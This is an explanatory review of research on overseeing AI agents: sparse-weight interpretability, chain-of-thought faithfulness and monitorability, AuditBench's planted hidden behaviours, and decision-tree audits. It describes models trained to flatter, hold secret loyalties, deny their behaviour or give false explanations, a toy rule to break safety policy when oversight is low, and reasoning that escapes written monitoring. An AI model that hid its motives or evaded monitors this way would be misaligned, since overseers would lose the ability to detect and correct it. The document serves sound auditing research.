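In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) checked how much of a network a reader could understand weight by weight. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a small program describing those places, such as "words that follow a quotation mark". The description passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The description also had to work on ten fresh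 samples of text.

In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights had a description that passed, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary small language model. Sparse training helps a lot, but about 85% of the non-zero weights still have no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Gao and colleagues suggest a use for sparse networks that takes less compute. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of each into those of the other. The sparse model then serves as a surrogate whose parts correspond to parts of the dense model. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark.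 A second test, on colons and new lines, had a weaker effect. They propose training such a surrogate only on a narrow type of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception.

### Reading what the agent writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Reading this reasoning is the easiest way to oversee such an agent. The reader needs no list of features and no access to the network, and the text can contain the agent's intentions as well as its actions.

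An agent's written explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. An overseer can test this by changing the fact given as the reason. Suppose an agent refuses a refund and writes that the customer's receipt is missing. If the overseer adds the receipt and the agent still refuses, the missing receipt was not the deciding factor. The overseer can also change something the explanation never mentions, such as the customer's name. If the answer changes, the explanation left out a cause.

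A fluent explanation can fail both tests. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models can write plausible reasoning that does not reflect the calculation behind their answers (cited in *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026).

Even so, developers increasingly rely on this reasoning text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text.

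Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report AISI's pre-release tests of new models. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6. If a model needs written steps to solve a problem, at least some of the important calculation has to appear in the text. If it doesn't need them, the text may still be accurate, but there is no guarantee. The result concerns mathematics, so it doesn't show how much an agent could plan without writing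 anything.

### Can these tools find a planted fault?

Researchers can test all of these methods by training a model to have a known fault and asking an investigator to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained each model not to confess to its behaviour.

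The investigator was another language model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Shifting the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
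| Writing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

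Tools that read or change the network's internal values helped with only some models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and among those with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. An overseer of a real agent usually won't know which kind of training it had.

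Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool that revealed good evidence when tested alone could still fail to help the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. Rachum and colleagues treat this as a direct warning for EvalXRL, their planned benchmark of repairs.

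### Decision trees hidden in language models

Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test in which the hidden fault is a decision tree with a depth between one and four. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no to cases with ten named fields. In one scenario, the question is whether to violate a safety policy. A model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

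A third of the models were trained to explain their answers truthfully, a third were trained to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and the rest had no training in explanation. An investigator saw ten cases with the model's answers, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict the answers to 90 more cases. The investigator could also have one extra source of information. The table compares the investigator's average accuracy with that of a simple program, which searched for trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote.

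| Model's training | Ten examples only | With the model's explanation | With the best internal tool | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful explanations | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| No explanations | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| False explanations | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% | 78.5% |

Asking the models for explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were truthful, but was slightly worse than not asking when the models had learned to give misleading ones. An overseer can't tell from the explanation alone which type of model they have. The study doesn't show how common misleading explanations are, since the researchers decided which models would give them.

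The best internal tool, relevance patching, traces an answer back through the network to estimate how much each field contributed. The other types of internal tool gave little or no benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that, for most of these tools, a field's score depended more on which field it was than on whether the model's rule used it.

They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

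gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ × I )

Here I is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool provides about the model's next answer beyond what the examples and the explanation provide. If I is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, I is close to zero and the tool can add almost nothing. A fair test of an internal tool therefore has to compare it with asking the model.

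Accuracy fell quickly as the trees got deeper. For models without training in explanation, accuracy with the best tool was 96.6% at depth one, 90.4% at depth two, 70.9% at depth three and 60.8% at depth four. At depth four, every method scored between about 57% and 61%. Always giving the model's more common answer would score between 50% and 60%, so the investigator had learned very little.

The limit of ten examples explains much of this. A tree of depth four has 16 leaves, so at least six had no example. At that depth, relevance patching still helped the investigator identify the right fields, but not the thresholds. Accuracy rose with more examples, and Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the investigator choose which cases to query. But they had made the task easy in other ways, because the investigator knew all ten fields by name and the rule it had to find was smaller than almost any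 tree that controls a robot.
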